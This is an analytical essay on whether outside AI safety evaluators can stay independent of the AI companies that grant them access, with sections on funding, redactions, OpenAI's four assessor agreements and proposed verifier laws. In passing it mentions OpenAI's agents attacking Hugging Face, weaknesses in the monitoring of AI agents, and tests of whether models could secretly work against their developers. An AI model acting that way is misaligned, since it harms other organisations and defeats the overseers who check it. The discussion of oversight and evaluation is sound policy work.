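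SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freer publication rights afterwards. A trial period is reasonable, since Anthropic needs to know that an evaluator can keep secrets. But it means that SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to promote it to a higher tier. Anthropic could remove much of the pressure on SecureBio by stating the criteria for promotion in advance and excluding the tone of the review from them.

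Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less authority, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't remove them. Gyges makes this objection, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism, but not the point about revocation. Neither NDTV nor Infobae mentions a fixed term for METR or any limit on Anthropic's right to end the arrangement. Ending it would hurt Anthropic's reputation, because Anthropic has publicly promised this access and METR could tell reporters that it had lost it. This gives METR some protection, though less than a contract or a law would.

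Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this does not address the concern about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably require METR to step aside.

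The familiarity threat is hard to avoid in a small field. Being friends with someone can make it harder for an evaluator to write that the person has been careless, whoever pays the evaluator's salary.

### Where METR's money comes from

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), charitable foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and wealthy individuals. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

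METR's rules on money are stricter than the open letter requires. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. *Why donate?* adds that METR can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Without this rule, employees could donate money that their company isn't allowed to give.

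The rule applies to employees but doesn't mention investors. A donor could profit from a gentle report on Anthropic if they own its shares, or from a harsh one if they own shares in a competitor. METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy and promises that its assessments will disclose any conflicts it can't remove. With many donors, each may have little influence, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing roughly how much each gives.

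METR does accept a significant number of free tokens from the companies it assesses. These are valuable because AI companies charge for the use of their models by the token, a small piece of text. METR has received such support for years. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it computing credits and some access that the public didn't have.

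An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so free tokens for that purpose aren't a gift. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. That is closer to a donation in kind, since it would otherwise have to buy the tokens or do less work. The accountants' definition of self-interest covers any benefit, not just cash. METR could resolve this concern by publishing the tokens' value, or by paying the normal price for those it doesn't need for an assessment.

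METR's role has changed more than its rules on fees. The same earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said METR should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because that work had consisted of informal pilots. METR is now the main outside check Anthropic cites, so a free benefit that hardly mattered in a research project deserves more scrutiny.

### Access as a form of payment

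Suppose METR paid for every token. It would still need things that only the companies can provide.

METR's own list of model evaluations has 15 entries between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights, so METR can test those models without asking permission. METR could buy access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models after release, like any other customer, but its reports would lose much of their value.

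When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access that customers can't get. In addition to the final model, it received a version that OpenAI called "railfree", and it could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

A company can therefore put pressure on an evaluator that it has never paid. Take a non-profit that raises $10 million a year, $6 million of it for work that requires access to one AI company. If a harsh report carries a one-in-five chance of losing that access, the expected cost to the non-profit is

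0.2 × $6 million = $1.2 million a year.

An evaluator with a $6 million contract from the company would face the same expected loss as the donor-funded evaluator if it were equally likely to lose the money. In both cases, the company decides whether the funding continues.

METR's position is probably better than this example suggests. It works with several developers and could continue if one of them denied it access. Its donors might also admire it for publishing a report that led a developer to end their partnership. But METR raised its $71 million partly for risk assessments, studies of monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents, and it can't do most of that work without the companies' cooperation.

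METR has reported weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and in November published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, so dependence on access has clearly not silenced it. But outsiders can't see whether METR has ever dropped a question, softened a sentence or asked for less access than it wanted to stay welcome. The evaluators may not know either, if Moore and colleagues are right that most bias is unconscious.

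More evaluators would not necessarily solve this. If five groups compete for one place inside a company, each has more reason to be agreeable. An evaluator can safely annoy a company only if the company can't easily revoke its access, whether because of a long contract, a law or the embarrassment of being seen to do it.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

METR's reports of the past year show how widely the right to publish can vary, even for a single evaluator.

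In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from the standard terms of its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The terms treated the testers' own work as OpenAI's confidential information and required written approval before publication. OpenAI said it reviewed reports to protect secrets and check facts, but a tester still needed its permission to publish a damaging but accurate result. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. It is hard to justify involving the communications team if the only concerns are secrecy and accuracy.

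From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried a closer arrangement in which each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal systems. The researchers found weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

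Withholding a full description of security weaknesses is sensible, since attackers could use it. Hiding that something was redacted is harder to defend, because readers may then mistake a partial account for a complete one.

Anthropic gave METR more freedom to discuss redactions in an assessment published on November 5, but it also redacted a great deal. To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself.

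The result was uncomfortable for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, though it may have bothered investors less, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

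Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks.

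McCandlish's argument is plausible, but outsiders can't test it because Anthropic removed the evidence that would settle the question. He also noted that this work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report, but METR's embedded team works under the narrower, predefined categories. The November redactions are therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic will treat the embedded team's reports.

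Redactions can distort a report even when every remaining sentence is true. If an evaluator has five reassuring pieces of evidence and five worrying ones, and the company removes four of the worrying ones as trade secrets, readers see five reassuring pieces and one worrying one. If the evaluator can say that four important pieces are missing, readers will at least know not to draw conclusions from a tally of the rest. If it can also say whether the missing pieces were reassuring or worrying, most of the distortion disappears.

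Financial audits also keep most of the evidence private. Investors never see the auditor's working papers, but inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can. No comparable inspector reviews METR's evidence for its readers. A second evaluator with the same access, chosen by someone else, could read the unredacted report and say whether the evidence supports it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

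On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | Task | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to have confidential information removed |
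| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

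METR takes no payment for this kind of work. The accounts of the agreements in Mother Jones and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* don't mention who pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. In 2025, OpenAI said its policy was to offer all its outside assessors compensation, in cash, free use of its models or both. It said that some had declined and that no payment ever depended on the results. OpenAI has therefore probably offered to pay the other three, but they may not have accepted. Each could state at the front of its first report whether it was paid and by whom.

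OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Zvi Mowshowitz cites on his blog, thezvi. Refusing that much money is decent evidence that Goodfire's owners value their independence. But OpenAI might make another offer, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the open letter's three conditions don't cover that possibility.

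Goodfire will also help OpenAI debug its training, which makes it partly a contractor. This work could make the models safer. But if OpenAI later asked Goodfire to judge whether those models were safe, Goodfire would be assessing the results of its own work, a self-review threat much like the one Andersen faced over the Raptors.

Much of the criticism concerns access. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would be treated much like employees. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public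 Radio). However, OpenAI says Transluce will have access to researchers who can provide context.

The limits on conversations with employees may do the most harm. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Many employees who think a manager has ignored a warning would therefore keep quiet, because the company would learn that they had spoken to Apollo.

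Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. Suppose an engineer says that a safeguard was switched off for a week. Apollo could ask for the records and publish the claim if they confirmed it. If it found no records, it would ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. This right is valuable because it makes a refusal visible, but it only helps if the engineer speaks up in the first place.

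Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' research teams. Background checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. It would be more worrying if OpenAI could reject individuals without giving a reason, because it could then exclude the most persistent critics.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The assessors will see training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, far more than a paying customer gets.

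Four months is also a big improvement on the time investigators had in the summer, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit initially got two days on site, later extended to six in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

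The evaluators' narrow tasks are a more serious limitation. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed, though METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce will examine tests that OpenAI designed, much as auditors check figures a client has prepared, though it will also be able to run independent tests. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a task Amodei put first among the duties of Anthropic's evaluators.

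OpenAI doesn't need to dismiss an evaluator under these agreements, because it can let them lapse. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information about release decisions. METR's second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope. The prospect of better access later gives both evaluators a reason to be careful about displeasing OpenAI now. The Italian evidence on auditors in their last term suggests that a single long, non-renewable contract would be better.

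### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Before the agreements were announced, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its report about the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

The reported reason for the dismissals was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz, who gives this account, takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, and an employee can break confidentiality rules with good intentions. Companies will also be less willing to admit evaluators if they can't trust their own staff to respect the agreed limits.

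Korbak, one of the three researchers, wrote that Altman's September pledge now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when OpenAI had publicly committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

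The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have retreated from its pledge. Outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair without knowing what information the researchers shared and with whom.

The effect on other employees may be the same whoever was right. Embedded evaluators rely on insiders to tell them where to look, and OpenAI staff now know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders lost their jobs over sharing information. A cautious employee will probably say less than the rules allow. Enron had to ask Andersen to move an inconvenient partner off its account, but an AI company can remove the employees an evaluator relies on without anyone's agreement. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and protection for staff who follow them, would help both sides. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which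 would be a good start.

### What a common fund could change

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the work needed. Figures from 2026 give this some support. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture is at least $200 million a year, nearly three times the commitments METR raised during an exceptionally good six months. If the companies' contractors have far more money than the independent groups, they can hire more people and carry out more of the evaluations.

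A common fund would break the direct link between Anthropic's money and Faculty's reports. It would not address Accenture's business selling Claude, and an evaluator paid by the fund would still need a company's permission to enter. Central payment would probably have to be combined with random assignment, as it was in Gujarat.

The proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the fund's first money. If the Forum also chose the evaluators, a single company would find it harder to punish an evaluator for a critical report, but the Forum's members might all prefer evaluators who don't ask for too much.

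## Laws that let AI developers hire their verifiers

No American law required Anthropic or OpenAI to admit outside evaluators, and none stops either company from dismissing them. Several lawmakers want the law to provide for outside checks through independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check whether AI developers meet set safety outcomes.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Under her "regulatory markets" proposal, developers must pay for oversight by private regulators, which governments license and hold to safety standards. Fathom, a non-profit, turned a related proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation. In most versions, the government approves verifiers, and the developer chooses and pays one of them.

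### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan as a co-sponsor. Its IVO rules cover developers that in the past three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

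The process would work like this:

1. An Under Secretary in the Commerce Department licenses verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods and must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Each very large developer "shall retain" a licensed verifier.
3. The verifier gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months it reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, and it sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
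4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the fixes are enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to suspend the model.

This is a big improvement on the 2026 agreements. The developer can't keep a finished report from the government, though it could still bargain over a draft. The Under Secretary can also read the unredacted report and decide whether the developer has removed too much from the public version.

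The rules on money are weaker. The bill also requires a larger group of developers to undergo a separate yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. It forbids paying for that audit based on the results, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs contains neither rule, even though an IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework is any good. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days. Those regulations would probably ban payment based on results, but a later Under Secretary could loosen them without a vote in Congress.

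It is also unclear how a verifier could be independent of "the artificial intelligence industry" if AI developers supply all its income. Officials would probably treat the ordinary fee as unavoidable, as the SEC does in its independence test.

Nothing in the section limits how long a developer can keep the same verifier or stops it from replacing one that wrote a harsh report. The Under Secretary would still have that report, so switching would help a developer less than it helped the banks that dropped a rating agency before it published anything.

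Developers could most easily shop for a favorable verifier where verifiers can honestly disagree, and the bill allows a lot of disagreement. It defines acceptable safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might expect a model to greatly speed up medical research, while another might expect only a modest improvement on last year's model. A developer could hire the more optimistic verifier without anyone being dishonest.

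### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if its methods become obsolete, or if it loses its independence.

Another ground for revoking a licence does more to discourage leniency. A verifier loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to put every serious problem in writing. They might also list dozens of minor ones to protect themselves, which would make their reports less useful.

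The threat depends on failures coming to light. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before being exposed. The rating agencies showed that a loss of reputation that is years away can matter much less to a firm than a fee due this year.

Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless someone proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Even then, a verifier that met its legal obligations is not liable. Some protection is reasonable, because no small non-profit could pay for a disaster and few would take the work if they had to. But fear of lawsuits may help keep company auditors strict, and these verifiers would have much less reason to fear being sued.

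Developers would also benefit because the bill, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, overrides state laws that impose new duties on them in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. This benefit doesn't depend on a favourable assessment, so it gives developers no extra reason to seek a lenient verifier.

### How SB 813 both failed and became law

California's governor approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the approved text, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, confirms the signing. The AI Frontiers essay says instead that the bill "failed this session".

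The confusion arises because legislators rewrote the bill but kept its number. In April 2025 it would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI that an approved private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By July 2026 it proposed a state commission to write safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Amendments on August 24 removed the commission too, according to BSA, a software trade group that still had significant concerns about the bill. The liability shield the essay describes did fail, but a much milder SB 813 passed.

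The new law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and how they can lose that status. Conflicts of interest that impair independence are among the grounds the agency must consider. An IVO can accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not payment that depends on the result. The limit to market rates is sensible, since an inflated fee can be a bribe even if it isn't tied to the result. It may be hard to apply, though, when a few developers make up nearly the whole market.

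Developers don't have to use an IVO. If one does and is later sued over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives the developer a small advantage in court. The clause doesn't require the audit to have been favourable, so a developer could cite a critical audit as evidence of its diligence, although the other side would presumably cite the criticism.

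### Registered auditors and other state laws

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more broadly. From January 2029, only registered auditors can sell covered audits, and misconduct can get them removed from the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

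An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, and 12 months before auditing a company that had employed them. The digest of the final law describes only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit. On that reading, an auditor could apply the day after signing the report, unless the general rule on conflicts prevents it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is stricter about the top finance jobs at a listed company.

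California has repeatedly dropped audit requirements from AI bills. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, early versions of SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, would have required audits, but the enacted laws do not. SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require them either.

The Illinois legislature went further by passing SB 315, which requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to retain an outside auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the governor signalled that he would sign it. Each report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. According to the committee's account, auditors must also follow generally accepted standards, but industry groups in California had told legislators that comprehensive standards for AI audits didn't exist yet. Without settled standards, an auditor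 will find it harder to tell a client that it has failed.

Connecticut chose a pilot scheme in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) over several years. AI Frontiers reports that an IVO's certificate will help a company in court without fully shielding it. That legal value gives companies a reason to shop for a lenient verifier. If the department approves all five, companies will have some choice, but there will still be few enough verifiers for the department to watch closely.

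### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union already has a similar system for social networks, search engines and online shops. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The platform chooses the auditor, subject to three main limits:

- The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
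- It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

These limits are more specific than the American rules on IVOs, but an audit firm can still sell the platform unrelated services. The first limit also wouldn't clearly cover a relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Most had hired a large accounting firm, and in many of the reports the auditors found that the platform had broken at least one obligation. So auditors do sometimes report violations by the clients who choose and pay them.

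The results are less impressive than they sound. A single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion may reflect a fairly small fault. Where the law was vague, auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks that the platform had supplied. Some gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, where an independent view would have been most useful. No one randomly assigned auditors to any of the platforms, so we can't tell how much stricter the reports would have been if the platforms hadn't chosen their own auditors.

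A lenient audit is less dangerous because the Commission can run its own investigations and fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, whatever the auditor concludes.

The White House accord has no such regulator, and no one risks losing a licence if an outside checker's work is poor. It also gives companies a lot of freedom by letting them use an evaluator instead of an auditor. OpenAI's agreements in support of the accord include Transluce's six-week engagement.

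### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of IVOs argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the people who build it, and that any technical rule they write will soon be out of date. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of putting detailed standards into law. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, expect it to create a market that draws engineers, security researchers and auditors into verification. Most of the expertise now sits inside the labs. (Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored SB 813.)

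These are good arguments for private verifiers, but not for letting developers choose them. A government could license the same firms, let them develop the same methods, and assign one to each developer.

Letting developers choose their verifiers has some advantages. A company knows which verifiers can understand its systems and which ones it trusts with its secrets. It can hire one in weeks, while a public tender might take months. It can also replace a verifier for being slow or incompetent, problems that an official who never works with the verifier may not notice.

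Verifiers compete on whatever the customer cares about. Suppose a strict verifier would probably delay a new model by a month, costing the developer $300 million, and a lenient one wouldn't. Even if the strict verifier waived a fee of $5 million or $10 million, the developer would still have a powerful reason to pick the lenient one. Fathom hopes for a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers, but some of the evidence on Fitch suggests that paid bond raters gave more generous ratings when they faced more competition.

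Licensing sets a minimum standard for verifiers competing for developers' business, but that standard is reliable only where the government can check a verifier's work. On matters of judgment, verifiers could be lenient in ways the regulator wouldn't notice, and the developer would still decide which verifier to pay.

### Can insurance price a loss that no insurer could pay?

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has reason to want an honest assessment. Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural clients for auditors because they profit from measuring risk accurately.

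This works only up to the amount the insurer would have to pay. If a disaster has a yearly probability p and would cause a loss L, and the policy pays out at most C, the insurer's expected cost is

p × min(L, C).

Suppose a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and the policy covers $20 billion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $20 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the probability would save society $500 million a year and the insurer $10 million. The safeguard is worth having, but no insurer would cut the premium by enough to pay for it. A different safeguard that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save society $900 million a year and the insurer nothing.

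Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because an insurer with $50 billion can't pay a $1 trillion claim, even if it has sold a policy for that amount. Insurers can share large risks with one another, but that helps most when the risks are independent, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims all over the world on the same day. Tech Policy Press likewise notes that AI risks are systemic and global, which makes them harder to insure than the more local risks of cars.

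An insurer can price such a policy, but the price will leave out most of the harm. A government could charge the developer for the rest, but it would need its own estimate of p and L, which the insurer was supposed to provide. The United States has had a version of this problem in nuclear power since the 1950s. Reactor operators buy private insurance for the first layer of damage and share the cost of a second layer, and the law caps their liability above that.

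Insurance looks much better for smaller disasters. Under the FRONTIER Act, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Insurers can pay losses of a few billion dollars, so in that range they would have money at stake and good reason to send in a strict evaluator.

Insurers may not be ready, though. Freedman and Hadfield say insurers have no trusted outside assessments to base prices on, and they expect insurance to follow verification. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule on insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from policies, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover them. And if developers can choose among insurers, an insurer that wants to grow quickly might accept a generous assessment despite the risk of larger claims later.

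### A levy and assigned verifiers

Under the Tech Policy Press plan for a common fund, companies might pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

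The rate seems low. Anthropic plans to invest at least $200 million a year with Accenture, and a company would have to spend $400 billion on capital to owe the fund that much. Contributions are also voluntary at first, so a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying.

A compulsory levy would fix this. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives already requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers a fee that covers the cost of registering them. Congress could add the verifiers' pay to that fee and have the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers, while keeping the bill's strong rights of access. This would resemble the system that made pollution auditors in Gujarat far more truthful.

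The bill may allow a form of back-check, since the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and can apparently assign it to a verifier the developer didn't choose. If officials ordered these assessments at random, every verifier would know that a competitor might repeat its work, but ordering them only after an accident would do little to deter leniency.

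Some auditing may belong with government. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry, all of which arguably apply to frontier AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, could examine governance and security or test a model from the outside.

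In one study's scheme, auditors chosen by the client are lenient because they hope to be chosen again, while auditors appointed by a public body seek reappointment through quality. These are idealised types, and the study didn't measure which regimes work best. Public tenders are slow, and a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of specialist staff. An official who assigns verifiers could use the power to punish a company that has annoyed the government or to protect a favourite. Random assignment from a list of qualified verifiers would leave less room for such abuse.

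### If developers keep the choice

Congress may well leave the choice of verifier to developers, since the industry prefers it and the bill is already written that way. Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards that would help even if it does.

Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. This would reveal ties like Accenture's, although readers may not know how much less to trust an audit because of them. People moving from AI companies to auditors, or the reverse, would have to wait before starting, which is roughly the rule California dropped.

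Standard terms of engagement may be the most useful of these ideas. OpenAI gave each of four assessors a different set of rights. If every contract had to include the same rights to interview staff and publish findings, developers couldn't favour whichever assessor asked for the fewest rights.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to take away an auditor's accreditation. They would give legal protection only to auditors who follow established good practice, and they want to avoid leaving victims with nobody to sue. Under the more generous House bill, a verifier that did careless work could lose its licence but would normally keep its immunity.

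None of these safeguards stops a developer from dropping a verifier it finds too strict. The FRONTIER Act could address this by fixing the verifier's term at several years and requiring the Under Secretary's consent to end it early.

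## Independent managers and trustees paid by the borrower

The verifiers in these bills report what they find, and someone else decides how to respond. American property lenders have long used a stronger check, requiring the borrower to appoint an outsider who must consent before it can file for bankruptcy. The borrower pays this person, much as an AI company would pay a custodian. In 2009, one of the country's largest mall owners replaced some of these outsiders shortly before it filed, and a court found that the contracts didn't prohibit this.

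### Why lenders wanted a say in bankruptcy

General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 shopping centres in 44 states and had about 750 subsidiaries and affiliates. A separate company typically owned each mall and borrowed against that mall alone. If the parent or another mall got into trouble, the lender would still have a claim on a healthy business with few other debts.

Bankruptcy threatened this separation. A company that files under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code usually stays in control while it renegotiates its debts, and in the meantime its lenders can't seize their collateral. A struggling parent might therefore put a healthy subsidiary into bankruptcy for the parent's own benefit. Most courts refuse to enforce a subsidiary's promise never to file, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blocking Director May Not Prevent Bankruptcy Remote Entity From Filing Bankruptcy*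 (2017). Many lenders instead required each subsidiary to have one or two independent managers who had to consent to any filing.

The operating agreements of Faneuil Hall Marketplace in Boston and the Saint Louis Galleria, for example, required the written consent of every manager, including both independent ones. Corporation Service Company (CSC), a firm that also handles routine filings for companies, supplied the independent managers. At least two of its people served on the boards of more than 150 General Growth subsidiaries, and they seem to have had no expertise in real estate.

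The contracts' definition of "independent" excluded anyone who earned revenue from the company, but it made an exception for managers who came from a nationally recognised supplier or received customary fees. The drafters evidently noticed the issuer-pays conflict and decided to allow it.

### Removed in March, told in April

General Growth's malls were making money, but the company relied on new loans to repay old ones, and in 2008 lending against commercial property almost stopped. While it was considering bankruptcy, it removed the CSC managers from some subsidiaries and appointed two new ones, Charles Cremens and John Howard. The boards voted to file on April 15, 2009, and 360 companies in the group filed the next day. The CSC managers did not know they had been removed until General Growth wrote to CSC on the day of the filing, six weeks after the removals took effect on March 4.

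The company's president, Thomas Nolan, testified that the subsidiaries needed managers who understood restructuring and had time to study each property. He said the company had kept the change quiet to avoid publicity about its plans, and that no contract required it to tell the old managers. These explanations are reasonable, since a rumour of bankruptcy can seriously damage a company and someone who serves on 150 boards can't give each one much attention.

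Even so, a company that picks a manager after it has started planning a bankruptcy is likely to pick someone open to filing. Selbst (2026), in *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance*, describes the growing use of directors, often restructuring professionals, who join a board shortly before a filing and may have to evaluate claims against the company's own insiders.

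### The court's reasoning

Several lenders asked the bankruptcy court in New York to dismiss the filings that affected them. They argued that the subsidiaries had filed in bad faith, partly because General Growth had replaced the managers. Judges rarely find bad faith. According to the law firm Vorys, they have typically done so only when the owner of a single property filed just before foreclosure, or when a clearly solvent company was trying to escape a lawsuit.

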